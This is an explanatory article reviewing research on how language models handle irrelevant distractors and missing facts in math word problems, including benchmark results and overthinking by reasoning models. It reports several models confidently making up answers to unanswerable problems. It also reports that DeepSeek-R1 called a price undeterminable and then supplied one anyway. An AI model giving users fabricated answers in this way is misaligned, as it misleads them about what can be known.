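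There seem to be no published figures for the strongest models of late 2026. Given what those models can do in research mathematics, it would be surprising if many of them subtracted the small kiwis. Like the captain problem, the kiwi problem is now too well known to show whether irrelevant sentences still mislead them.

### Adding distractors one at a time

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp both compare problems with and without a distractor. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a set of artificial problems that vary the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately to test how the damage grows.

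Each problem starts as a graph whose points are quantities. An arrow from one quantity to another means the second depends on the first. A program picks a chain of quantities that leads to the one in the question, and the chain's length is the number of reasoning steps. The program then attaches extra quantities that the chain never uses, turns everything into sentences and shuffles them.

In one example problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has 4 times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. How many meat markets does the Arts Campus have? The successive quantities are 3, 4 and 16. The text also mentions 4 supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and some seafood shops whose number depends on the other three quantities, but neither affects the answer. The sentence patterns come from the artificial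 problems of Ye and colleagues. Here too the arithmetic keeps only remainders, this time after dividing by 5, so the final answer is 1.

The program can identify which quantities a solution needs, so it can check each line of a model's working. Under the main score, step accuracy, a solution passes only if every equation is correct and uses only quantities already worked out. A solution also fails if it strays from the chain of needed quantities.

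The team tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors. All six got worse as the number of distractors increased. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

The strict marking is probably part of the reason these scores look so bad for models that could do school arithmetic. A pupil who worked out the number of seafood shops, realised the question didn't ask for it, and then gave the right number of meat markets would fail. Final answers stayed right much more often than the working did, although there were only five possible remainders, so a blind guess would be right one time in five. None of the six was a reasoning model.

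The number of steps matters as well. According to Yang, Huang and colleagues, the error rate E grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors m:

E ∝ m^δ

The exponent δ sets how fast errors grow, and it is larger for problems with more steps. For Grok, the reported values are about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones.

The second exponent doesn't fit the paper's own accuracies. With δ = 0.49, going from 1 distractor to 15 would multiply the errors by 15^0.49, or nearly four. Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. Quadrupling it would have put it above 100%. Perhaps the team fitted the curve to a different score. The finding that errors grow with both distractors and steps is plausible, but the formula isn't safe to use.

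### What training on distractors changes

The test of existing models did not show why distractors hurt performance, because the models' training data is secret. So the team trained versions of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps, varying only the number of distractors in the training problems. It then tested each version on new problems of the same lengths.

| Distractors in training | Step accuracy, test problems with distractors | Step accuracy, test problems without |
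|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Moderate number | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| A mixture | 73.2% | 78.1% |

In the top row, a model trained only on problems without distractors solved 82% of such problems but 36% of those with distractors. Its training was like that of a pupil whose textbook never includes an unnecessary number. Training with many distractors more than doubled the 36% without reducing accuracy on clean problems. Oddly, training with only a few distractors improved accuracy on problems with distractors but reduced it on clean ones.

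The benefit shrank on problems longer than any in training. The version trained with many distractors averaged 18.6% on these, and the one trained with none averaged 13.2%. Adding a search procedure, which uses a second model to score partial solutions and drops the bad ones, raised the 18.6% to 24.2%.

A billion-parameter model trained on supermarket problems is very different from a commercial chatbot. But the result agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that a model whose problems included irrelevant quantities throughout training rarely calculated anything it didn't need. Language models seem able to learn to ignore irrelevant numbers if their training problems contain some.

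### Where the wrong subtraction comes from

Qu and Gomes looked for the point inside a model where a distractor causes errors. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, which processes text through 80 successive layers. By comparing the model's internal activity on different versions of a problem, and by copying activity from one version into another, they found that it handles a word problem in four stages. It has removed names and other story details by layer 22, selected the operations by layer 36, and filled in the numbers by layer 40. It calculates in the remaining layers.

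In problems with a misleading statement, the errors arose at the second stage, when the model chooses its operations. Qu and Gomes traced them to a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads drew on the distractor, some pushing the model towards the wrong plan and others pushing against it. Strengthening the opposing heads repaired about half of the failures. Switching off either set ruined the model's performance on problems it normally solved, so neither can simply be removed.

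On this account, a model that answers 185 reads the numbers correctly and can subtract, but plans a subtraction that doesn't belong there. Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded from such errors that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Qu and Gomes think the models follow an orderly procedure with one weak stage. Changing the suspected heads changed the answers on half of the problems, which is evidence that those heads contribute to the errors. The intervention failed on the other half, so there may be other causes.

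### The statistical objection

Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that models reason, mainly because of the distractor results and because models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the 100 original problems, even though only the names and numbers had changed. The researchers suspected that the models had seen the originals in training.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute the second finding. They re-ran 20 of the 25 models, leaving out the four from OpenAI and one that had technical problems. Their statistical method accounts for the 50 versions of each problem not being independent. A model that struggles with one template may fail all 50 versions, which a simple test would count as 50 independent failures. With the better method, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

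Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than in the originals, although the Apple team had written that the range did not increase significantly. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder however a model reasons. After Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the change stopped being significant in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, it also went away under each of four other prompt formats.

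In reply to an earlier critique by Ivanova and others, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive significance testing adds much to their paper. The effect is small in at least one newer model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, using a chain of thought, scored 1.3 points lower on altered versions of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems than on the originals.

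Długosz and colleagues tested only changes of names and numbers, and they state in a footnote that irrelevant clauses, like the one about the kiwis, are outside the scope of their paper. Their objection about larger numbers can't explain the effect of these clauses, because GSM-NoOp uses the GSM-Symbolic templates with a statement added, so the fair comparison is between those two sets. Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the 100 original problems, 79% with new names and numbers, and 22% with the added statement. Luck might explain the first loss of 8 points on 100 problems, but not the further loss of 57.

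The general warning still applies to o1-preview's smaller drop of 15 points. That figure comes from at most 100 underlying problems, and nobody has retested it with the stricter method.

### The argument from conversational relevance

Another objection is that the added sentences can make the problems ambiguous, because people usually mention a fact for a reason. If a friend says that five of the kiwis were small and then asks how many there are, a listener may wonder whether the small ones are supposed to count. A model trained on human writing would learn the same expectation, so subtracting five might be a reasonable guess at what the writer wanted.

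Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, defend a general version of this view, arguing that people write mathematics for other people, so the way someone presents a problem conveys information beyond its logic. In one experiment, GPT-4o turned equations into word problems and then tried to recover each equation from its story. It returned the original equation 52% of the time and the same equation with its sides swapped only 0.2% of the time, although the two are mathematically equivalent. Evidently, GPT-4o's stories preserved the order of the sides, and it could recover that order from them. The paper's only claim about distractors is that extraneous information can affect how a reader interprets a problem, which it did not test.

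The excuse works best for a problem about a café, where a customer buys 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the customer plans to give away 3 of the loaves and 2 of the muffins. The official answer is $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. Since the "if" clause is part of the question, many people would assume they were meant to use it.

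Liam's school supplies are a weaker case. The remark about inflation is also part of the question, but the question is about what he pays now, and o1-preview used last year's prices. The kiwi problem is weaker still. Although the word "but" suggests an exception, 185 is wrong because the smaller kiwis still count.

The expectation that every sentence is relevant probably did not cause most of the errors. When Shi and colleagues told Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, its accuracy with a chain of thought rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the distractors. Sentences about shoe sizes also lowered accuracy somewhat, though no sensible reader would think that a stranger's shoe size affects the price of a Ferris wheel ride.

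Before each GSM-NoOp problem, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the model eight others from the same set, with solutions that ignored the extra statement. This made no difference to Llama3-8B and made Phi-3 slightly worse. They also tried showing eight solved versions of the same problem with different numbers and no distractor, which didn't help the main models either. Llama3-8B and Phi-3 are both small, and Shi and colleagues raised Codex's score from 72.4% to 76.8% with a similar method. Even so, a solver that used the extra statement only because it assumed everything in a problem was relevant should have changed its answers after eight examples.

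So ambiguity about whether the added sentence is relevant explains a minority of the errors made by models from 2023 and 2024. It may explain a larger share of the errors newer models still make, since a model that correctly ignores shoe sizes could still get the donated bread problem wrong. Checking this would require counting the ambiguous problems in GSM-NoOp, which is not public.

### Children given irrelevant numbers

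Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding to vary so much when only the names in a problem change, but they tested no students. For distractors, there is some evidence that children are also substantially affected.

*Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information in a group of specific poor problem solvers* (Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto, 1999) compared children who were good at arithmetic word problems with children who were poor at them but had similar vocabularies. The poor solvers remembered less of the information needed to solve a problem and more of the irrelevant information. They also did worse on memory tasks in which they had to keep irrelevant items out of mind. The researchers think these children have trouble suppressing information that they have read but don't need.

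In a larger study, *Cognitive and linguistic predictors of mathematical word problems with and without irrelevant information*, Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016) followed 701 American second-graders through a school year. They tested the children's arithmetic, language, working memory and other abilities in the autumn, and gave them both kinds of word problem in the spring. Arithmetic, earlier skill at word problems, language and working memory predicted success on both kinds. Nonverbal reasoning, the ability to see patterns in shapes and figures, predicted success only on the problems with irrelevant information. Picking out the relevant numbers therefore seems to require something that ordinary word problems don't.

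Both studies are about which children struggle, so they don't provide a drop in accuracy to compare with the models' drop of 15 to 63 points. But if distractors cause errors in children who are learning to reason about problems, then a model's loss of accuracy from a distractor doesn't by itself prove that the model doesn't reason at all.

The causes may still differ. A child has to remember the story while calculating, and an unneeded number takes up some of that memory. A language model has the whole text available at every step, so its mistakes are less likely to come from forgetting the relevant part. The training experiment with GSM-DC suggests that a model's difficulty comes largely from training on problems without unneeded numbers. Children get much the same practice from their textbooks, but neither study varied what the children had been taught.

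## Confident answers to problems with a missing fact

Researchers make a missing-premise problem by taking an ordinary solvable problem and removing a fact that the answer depends on. The kiwi problem, by contrast, contains an unnecessary sentence. The captain problem never had an answer, but a missing-premise problem has a solvable original, so researchers can check whether a model that makes up an answer can do the arithmetic when the fact is included.

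### What counts as a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition. Take a question Q and a set of premises P, which are the facts in the problem. F(P, Q) is the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Now remove one premise and call the remaining set P′. P′ and Q form a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

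The bars denote the number of answers in a set, so exactly one answer follows from the full set of premises. This is no longer true when the premise is removed.

In one example from Fan and colleagues, James runs three 60-metre sprints 3 times a week, for a weekly total of 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. They then deleted the length of a sprint. James now runs 9x metres a week, where x is the unknown length, so no single figure follows from the text and F(P′, Q) is empty. The same is true of every problem that fits the definition, because removing a fact can't make a new answer follow.

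A model could sensibly point out that the length is missing, ask for it, or answer 9x. Researchers don't all mark these replies the same way, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

### Stories without a question

Patel and colleagues ran an early version of the test that removed the question instead of a fact. They took networks trained on complete word problems and gave them only the stories. In one story, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives 3 to Mary. The answer is 5 if the question is about Jack's pens and 8 if it is about Mary's. Without the question, the best network still gave the expected answer to most problems. Its accuracy fell by only 11 percentage points in one collection of problems and 18 in the other.

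Always choosing the most common type of equation would have scored only about 20%, so the network must have used the stories to choose the calculation. Patel and colleagues then looked at the problems the network had got wrong without the question. With the question restored, it solved only 71% of these in the first collection and 63% in the second, compared with 93% of the other problems in both.

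These networks could only produce an equation, so they could not abstain. Their answers show how predictable the problems were, but not what a program would do if it could mark a problem as unanswerable.

### UMWP, a set checked by people

Chatbots can object when a problem is unanswerable. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they do, using a dataset called UMWP. It has 2,600 answerable problems from SVAMP, GSM8K and two other collections, and 2,600 unanswerable ones. Two people made the unanswerable problems by altering existing ones, and the team kept a problem only if three volunteers all judged it unanswerable.

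| What is wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A needed fact is missing | 32% | Samanta has 8 points more than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric. What is their combined total? |
| A needed fact is vague | 49% | Jack got some emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening. How many more came after the morning than during it? |
| The conditions are unrealistic | 11% | How many triangles of zero height and zero width fit in a 2-inch square? |
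| The question is about a different object | 4% | Joshua pays $12.50 for 25 oranges and sells them at 60 cents each. What is his profit per apple? |
| The question is missing | 5% | Baker made 13 cakes, sold 91 and bought 154 more. How many? |

The first two types make up about four fifths of the set and fit the formal definition fairly well, since replacing a number with "some" effectively deletes it. The orange problem fits less clearly. Each orange cost 50 cents, and a reader who assumes "apple" is a slip will answer 10 cents, which is a minor mistake at most.

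Sun and colleagues scored models with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable problems a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4 scored 85 out of 100. Five volunteers averaged 93 on a sample of 200 problems, so people also missed some unanswerable problems or flagged answerable ones. The scoring program counted an algebraic expression, such as 9x for James's sprints, as a sign that the model had detected the missing fact.

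Other researchers now use UMWP to check their own methods. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, for example, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newly trained models on UMWP because the models' training problems came from other sources. UMWP's main weakness is that the original problems are public, so a model may remember the solvable version and supply the deleted number from memory.

### TreeCut

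*TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) avoids this by generating problems from scratch. Each problem is about food prices and starts as a tree, in which the points are prices and each link between two prices is an equation. The text states the one price attached directly to the root, and the solver works outwards from there to the price in the question.

In one example, a burger costs $14, and 3 scrambled eggs cost $4 less than 2 burgers. The eggs therefore cost $24, or $8 each. A BLT sandwich costs $13 less than 3 eggs, so it costs $11. The text also gives an equation for the price of pies, which isn't needed to work out these prices.

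The program makes the problem unanswerable by removing a fact needed to find the sandwich's price, in this case the sentence comparing eggs with burgers. The solver still knows that a sandwich costs $13 less than 3 eggs, but this is one equation with two unknown prices. The problem looks answerable at first sight because the text still compares the sandwich's price with the price of eggs.

Ouyang generated 500 cut problems for each path length and told the models to say so if a problem lacked the information needed to solve it. The table shows how often two OpenAI models answered anyway and how many of the uncut problems they solved.

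| Steps from the root to the answer | GPT-4o answered cut problem | o3-mini answered cut problem | GPT-4o solved uncut problem | o3-mini solved uncut problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 44% | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 18% | 25% | 94% | 100% |
| 6 | 47% | 19% | 85% | 100% |
| 8 | 64% | 26% | 84% | 100% |

Weak arithmetic is not the main cause of either model's failures. On the longest problems, GPT-4o solved 84% of the complete versions but recognised only 36% of those with a missing fact as unanswerable.

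Ouyang then varied the trees and found that GPT-4o answered more of the cut problems when the path was longer, the tree had extra branches not needed for the answer, or the items had longer names, such as "a burger at Bistro Nice". The extra branches are distractors, so unneeded facts apparently make it harder for the model to detect that a needed one is missing.

The position of the cut also mattered. On eight-step paths, GPT-4o answered more than 60% of problems when the cut was three to six steps from the question, and less than half when it was one, two or seven steps away. A cut near either end leaves one short piece of the path, and it may be easier to see that a short piece doesn't connect to anything.

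o3-mini showed a different pattern and did worst on the shortest problems. According to Ouyang, it tended to recognise the gap in these problems but then assumed something to get an answer. Showing it three solvable and three unsolvable problems with full solutions cut its made-up answers to between 2% and 4%. The same examples barely helped GPT-4o, which still answered 51% of the longest cut problems. So o3-mini mostly needed to learn what reply the researcher wanted, while GPT-4o often failed to find the gap.

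### Models in 2026

Newer models still answer many questions that lack a necessary fact. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that strong models got most solvable questions right but abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions with too little information.

Tong and colleagues wrote a new set of 274 problems with subtler gaps and graded each reply from 0 to 100. A model gets 100 points for asking for the missing fact, 75 for an algebraic answer like 9x, 50 for simply declining to answer, 25 for stating an assumption and answering, and 0 for making something up without saying so. GPT-5 averaged 20 points, so it can have earned 50 or more on at most 40% of the problems. The other eight models averaged between 4 and 12.

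The hardest test of this kind is part of *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a collection of new problems, many of them by professional mathematicians. The organisers rejected some submitted problems because they contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had more than one answer, and turned 99 of these into a refusal test. To score, a model must explain that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. A refusal that doesn't address the mathematics counts as wrong.

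The table gives the average over three attempts, next to each model's score on 340 sound problems at graduate or research level.

| Model | Flawed problems refused | Sound hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.1% | 18.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4% | 18.4% |
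| Kimi 2.5 | 30.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 8.0% |

Skill at mathematics did not make a model good at refusing flawed problems. GLM-5, an open model from China, refused more of them than any other model but solved fewer than 10% of the hard problems. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-235B found the flaw at least once in three attempts on only 5% of the problems, while a 4-billion-parameter model from the same series did so on 24%. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve results either.

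These scores are somewhat understandable, because contributors had to submit a full solution with every problem and so presumably thought the flawed ones were sound. Overlooking a flaw that a mathematician missed in their own problem is quite different from giving the captain an age. Models also caught more flaws than one would expect from the averages, since GLM-5 found the flaw at least once on 74% of the problems.

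Most of the models in the table came out in the second half of 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics. They may well refuse more flawed problems too, but Son and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume so.

### Telling the model that it may abstain

How often a model abstains depends heavily on whether the prompt mentions that the problem may be flawed. *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and Sui, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 GSM8K problems altered so that they no longer made sense. GPT-4 flagged 78 of them with an ordinary prompt and 96 when told to think critically and explain any errors. The published scores imply that it also wrongly flagged more of the 100 original problems, about 5 with the first prompt and about 19 with the second.

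GPT-4o's results on Fan and colleagues' problems support the same conclusion. Without a warning, it abstained on 47% of the GSM8K problems with a deleted number and 15% of the competition problems with a deleted premise. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used problems from the same two sets but let models reply that the question was too uncertain to answer. GPT-4o's F1 score was 82, which requires catching at least about 70% of the gaps.

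Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini scored only 58 and 60 on this measure. Ren and colleagues also deducted points when a model failed to solve a solvable olympiad problem and said the problem was flawed, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that these models overlooked more missing facts.

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested whether the language a problem is written in also matters. They translated an English set into French and Greek. The set had 313 solvable problems and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by removing or contradicting essential information. They gave the problems to six open models of up to 31 billion parameters, using two prompts. One told the model to solve the problem step by step, and the other added that it could call the problem unsolvable.

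With the first prompt, only two Qwen3 models abstained often on the unsolvable problems, about 25% of the time. The second prompt made all six models abstain much more often. It worked about equally well in all three languages for the multilingual models, but they wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier like the one Ye and colleagues used, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable. It then measured how often the probe's prediction matched the conclusion in the model's written reasoning. For Google's Gemma 4 on unsolvable problems in English, the two matched 27% of the time with the first prompt and 76% with the second. So Gemma's internal activity often contained signs of the flaw when its written reasoning treated the problem as solvable. However, a probe can pick up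 information that a model never uses, so this doesn't show that Gemma knew the problems were unsolvable.

The title refers to a weaker finding. In English, most of the models solved more problems, but their written verdicts matched the probe slightly less often. Gemma's verdicts matched 61.2% of the time overall in English and 62.6% in Greek, while Llama 3.1's matched more often in English. The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the language.

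This fits the idea of a didactic contract, since models abstain more readily when the prompt doesn't imply that every problem has a solution. But GPT-4o still failed on some TreeCut problems when explicitly invited to abstain, so the contract can't be the whole explanation.

### Which gaps models catch

Models are best at noticing that a question has nothing to do with its story. Fan and colleagues made 300 problems by swapping the questions between SVAMP stories. In one, Paco eats some of his cookies and the solver must find how many pencils "she" has. GPT-4o abstained on 96% of these problems and OpenAI's o1 on 99%. Strohmaier and colleagues likewise found that models mostly declined to answer problems like the one about the captain's age.

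A missing number in a coherent story is much easier to overlook. o1 abstained on 56% of the GSM8K problems with a deleted number, and on 31% of the competition problems, where spotting the missing premise takes real mathematics. The competition set has only 58 problems, but GPT-4o also abstained less often on it than on the GSM8K problems.

Contradictions also vary in how easy they are to see. Ma and colleagues contrast a dress that is "140g long", which a careful reader will notice at once, with a problem about Jeremy's tyres. The tyres turn 725 times every 2 miles and last for 10,440,000 turns, and Jeremy replaces them after 300,000 miles. The solver has to calculate to discover that the tyres wear out after 28,800 miles. Ma and colleagues report that models have more trouble with this sort of error, but give no separate figures for it.

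Tong and colleagues publish scores for six types of gap and conclude that models handle deleted numbers and vague relationships more easily than altered conditions. This is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. Each type's score appears to be its points divided by all 274 problems, not by the number of problems of that type, so a rare type would get a low score however well the models did.

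In one example, a contest awards points for correct answers and deducts points for wrong ones, but the text no longer gives the point values. Olivia answers all ten questions and scores 29, and the solver must find how many she got right. A model made up the missing values and gave a number.

In another problem, [n] means the sum of the factors of n, and the task is to find 11. The factors of 11 add up to 12, and those of 12 add up to 28. The altered version defines [n] only for numbers below 10, so [11] is undefined, but a model still answered 28. Many mathematicians would probably assume the restriction was a misprint and give the same answer.

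## Longer reasoning on problems that cannot be solved

Some models write at great length before they answer an unanswerable problem. Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the value of *a* and told it nothing else. It wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and then answered 2.

Researchers call this overthinking, which means writing far more reasoning than a problem needs without improving the response. Reasoning models also overthink easy problems that have answers, and may write hundreds of tokens to add 2 and 3. The team wanted to know how much worse overthinking gets when a needed fact is missing.

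### Four sets of unanswerable questions

The experiments used four sets of questions:

- 50 formulas assembled by a program, each with at least one undefined letter, such as ln(a + b)
- the 300 SVAMP stories with swapped questions
- 582 GSM8K problems with one number deleted
- the 58 competition problems with a deleted premise, from a collection called MATH

The researchers checked the altered word problems by hand and threw out any that were still solvable. For the GSM8K and MATH problems, they could use the originals to compare how much a model wrote with and without the missing fact.

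The team measured average response length in tokens, including the chain of thought, and the abstention rate, using GPT-4o to judge from the last two paragraphs of each response whether the model had abstained.

On the formulas, the judge was told to count any formula with variables as an answer, so it could have failed a model that correctly replied that ln(a + b) can't be simplified further. This may be why Gemini 1.5 abstained on only 20% of the formulas but 99% of the swapped questions.

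### Length and abstention

The team tested seven reasoning models and five ordinary chat models, which answer without a long chain of thought. The table shows eight of the twelve, with token counts for GSM8K problems.

| Model | Reasoning model | Tokens, intact problem | Tokens, number deleted | Abstained, number deleted | Abstained, swapped question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 96.3% |
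| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 99.0% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 99.0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 93.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 84.3% |
| S1.1-32B | Yes | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% | 57.0% |

All seven reasoning models wrote more when the number was missing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.6 times as much and o3-mini nearly four times as much. The five chat models all wrote slightly less. The paper's table gives two of the reasoning models, S1.1 and QwQ-32B, identical lengths on the intact problems of both GSM8K and MATH, which is probably a copying error.

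The extra text didn't buy better judgement. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 16 times as much as GPT-4o on the problems with a deleted number and abstained about a third as often. On the competition problems it wrote 7,268 tokens on average, against 3,200 for the intact versions, and abstained on 3.8%, which is two problems. (The published percentages fit a total of 52 problems, so six of the 58 seem to have dropped out.)

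The exception is o1, which abstained on more of the GSM8K problems than any chat model, though its lead over Gemini 1.5 was only about seven problems out of 582. Google's Gemma-2, a chat model, abstained more often than o1 on the formulas and the competition problems, but it also wrongly abstained on 11.5% of the intact competition problems. Still, o1 wrote more than twice as much when a number was missing and abstained as often as the best chat models, so a model can evidently reason at length and still end by correctly abstaining.

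The chat models declined 92% to 99% of the swapped questions, which are the closest of the four sets to the captain problem. Most reasoning models also did well, but took longer. DeepSeek-R1 declined 84% and wrote about 2,000 tokens per question, compared with 122 for GPT-4o. S1.1 and QwQ did much worse, failing to abstain on more than two in five questions.

### What fills the extra text

The team counted words typical of reasoning to find out what the models were writing. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to GSM8K problems, "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" together appeared about 4 times when the problem was intact and 45 times when a number was missing. "Alternatively" rose from about 2 to 17. "Check" rose only from 2.5 to 3.8, a smaller increase than that in response length. So most of the extra text seems to be guessing, with relatively little checking.

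S1.1 was asked to find the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, two Greek letters without definitions. Fan and colleagues found five habits in its long response: it went back to the question, recalled facts that might be relevant, proposed assumptions, expressed doubt and paused to review earlier steps. It considered interpretations involving a mathematical constant, the number of letters in the word "gamma", the positions of the letters in the Greek alphabet, a programming language and surface tension in chemistry. Near the end it reasoned that in a competition or puzzle the letters might be Greek numerals, in which gamma is 3 and xi is 60, and answered 63.

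S1.1 compared 63 with 17 and picked the number that the questioner seemed most likely to want, much like the older Grenoble pupil who divided the sheep by the dogs to get a believable age. Both followed the main rule of the didactic contract, that a question has an answer. Gemini 1.5 concluded in a few paragraphs that the same formula was undefined.

Much of DeepSeek-R1's response to a GSM8K problem also consisted of guesses about the questioner's intentions. Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the task is to find its original price. The guesses were that old best-sellers might have a standard discount, perhaps 25%, that the question might really be about sales tax, and that an earlier problem in the same set might have given the discount. The model wrote that the price was impossible to determine without more information, but then gave one based on an assumption. GPT-4o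 explained that the discount was missing and offered to calculate the price if the user supplied it.

The team also thinks the models repeat themselves. It split S1.1's responses into paragraphs and measured how similar the paragraphs were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.50 for problems with a missing number and 0.45 for intact ones. The difference is small, and the comparison included only responses of more than 50 paragraphs, which is unusually long for S1.1 on an intact problem.

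*Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a later study of problems that exceed a model's abilities, also found little plain repetition. Derivations that look coherent but contain subtle errors made up 57% to 68% of the futile reasoning, and successive new attempts made up another 30% to 40%. Literal loops fell from 13% to 2% as the problems got harder. These problems were too difficult for the model, not necessarily incomplete, but the new attempts resemble S1.1 working through the Greek alphabet.

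### How early the models voice suspicion

The long responses might make sense if the model needed that much text to discover that information was missing. To test this, the team gave GPT-4o each paragraph of a response and asked whether the paragraph expressed suspicion that the answer depended on an unstated condition.

On the GSM8K problems with a deleted number, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained such a doubt, on average in the second of about 54 paragraphs. All of S1.1's responses and 99.6% of QwQ's contained one, also by about the second paragraph. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses did so 83.3% of the time, at around the fourth paragraph. On the formulas, every response from all four models contained a doubt.

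These numbers are impressive, but the experiment has no control. Reasoning models express doubt about many things, and the team doesn't report how often the judge found the same suspicion in responses to intact problems. The judge's verdicts also varied so much that the team ran the judge three times on each paragraph.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, supply some of the missing comparison. They took 400 pairs of GSM8K problems, one intact and one with information removed, and looked for phrases that distinguish the reasoning on each kind. They ended up with 102 phrases, including "impossible to determine" and "without the details". As a model writes, their program tracks the density of these phrases:

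u = (number of phrases so far) / (number of tokens so far)

The program stops the model if u passes a threshold. To set the threshold, it records the highest density in each of the model's responses to solvable problems and picks a level that, for example, only 5% of those responses exceed. This step needs no examples of flawed problems. In tests on 12 reasoning models, the method saved tokens on flawed problems, especially in mathematics. It could only work if models write such phrases more densely when something is missing.

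A vague doubt is still weaker than a clear statement that a fact is missing. Gu and colleagues, who used some of the same problems, asked a judge whether each response as a whole detected the missing condition. This was true of 53% of responses from Qwen3-30B-Thinking and 45% from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so the figures near 100% probably include many passing doubts. Even on the lower figures, both models detected the missing condition more than twice as often as they abstained.

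### Passing the habit to another model

Two of the reasoning models in the table learned from written examples of reasoning. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's responses, a method called distillation. On problems with a deleted number, it wrote ten times as much as the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B and abstained 24.6% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the chat version.

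Fan and colleagues then tried to pass on the habit themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas and tested it on GSM8K. Before training, the model wrote about the same amount on intact and incomplete problems. Afterward, it wrote much more on both, with the longest responses on problems with a missing number, and it abstained less often.

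Fifty examples about formulas changed how a model handled stories about sprints and books. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so nearly all 50 examples would have shown a long search that ended in an answer to an unanswerable question, and a model that imitates them will do the same. The team reports no version trained on 50 of R1's responses to answerable problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of these particular examples from the effect of copying R1's long-winded style in general.

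### Is the lack of a length limit to blame?

The researchers argue that outcome-rewarded training rewards right answers but does too little to limit length, so models learn to keep trying until something works. They say other models then pick up the habit through distillation. The experiment with 50 responses supports the claim about distillation. The evidence for the claim about rewards is much weaker, because the researchers did not compare training with and without a length limit.

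The argument also doesn't explain why a model would use the 3,200 tokens that a weak limit on length allows. DeepSeek-R1 had the same training whether or not a number was missing, yet it stopped after about 1,200 tokens on an intact problem. A more complete explanation might be that the model usually stops when it has an answer that holds up. If a fact is missing, no answer holds up, and training has never made "this can't be answered" a good place to stop.

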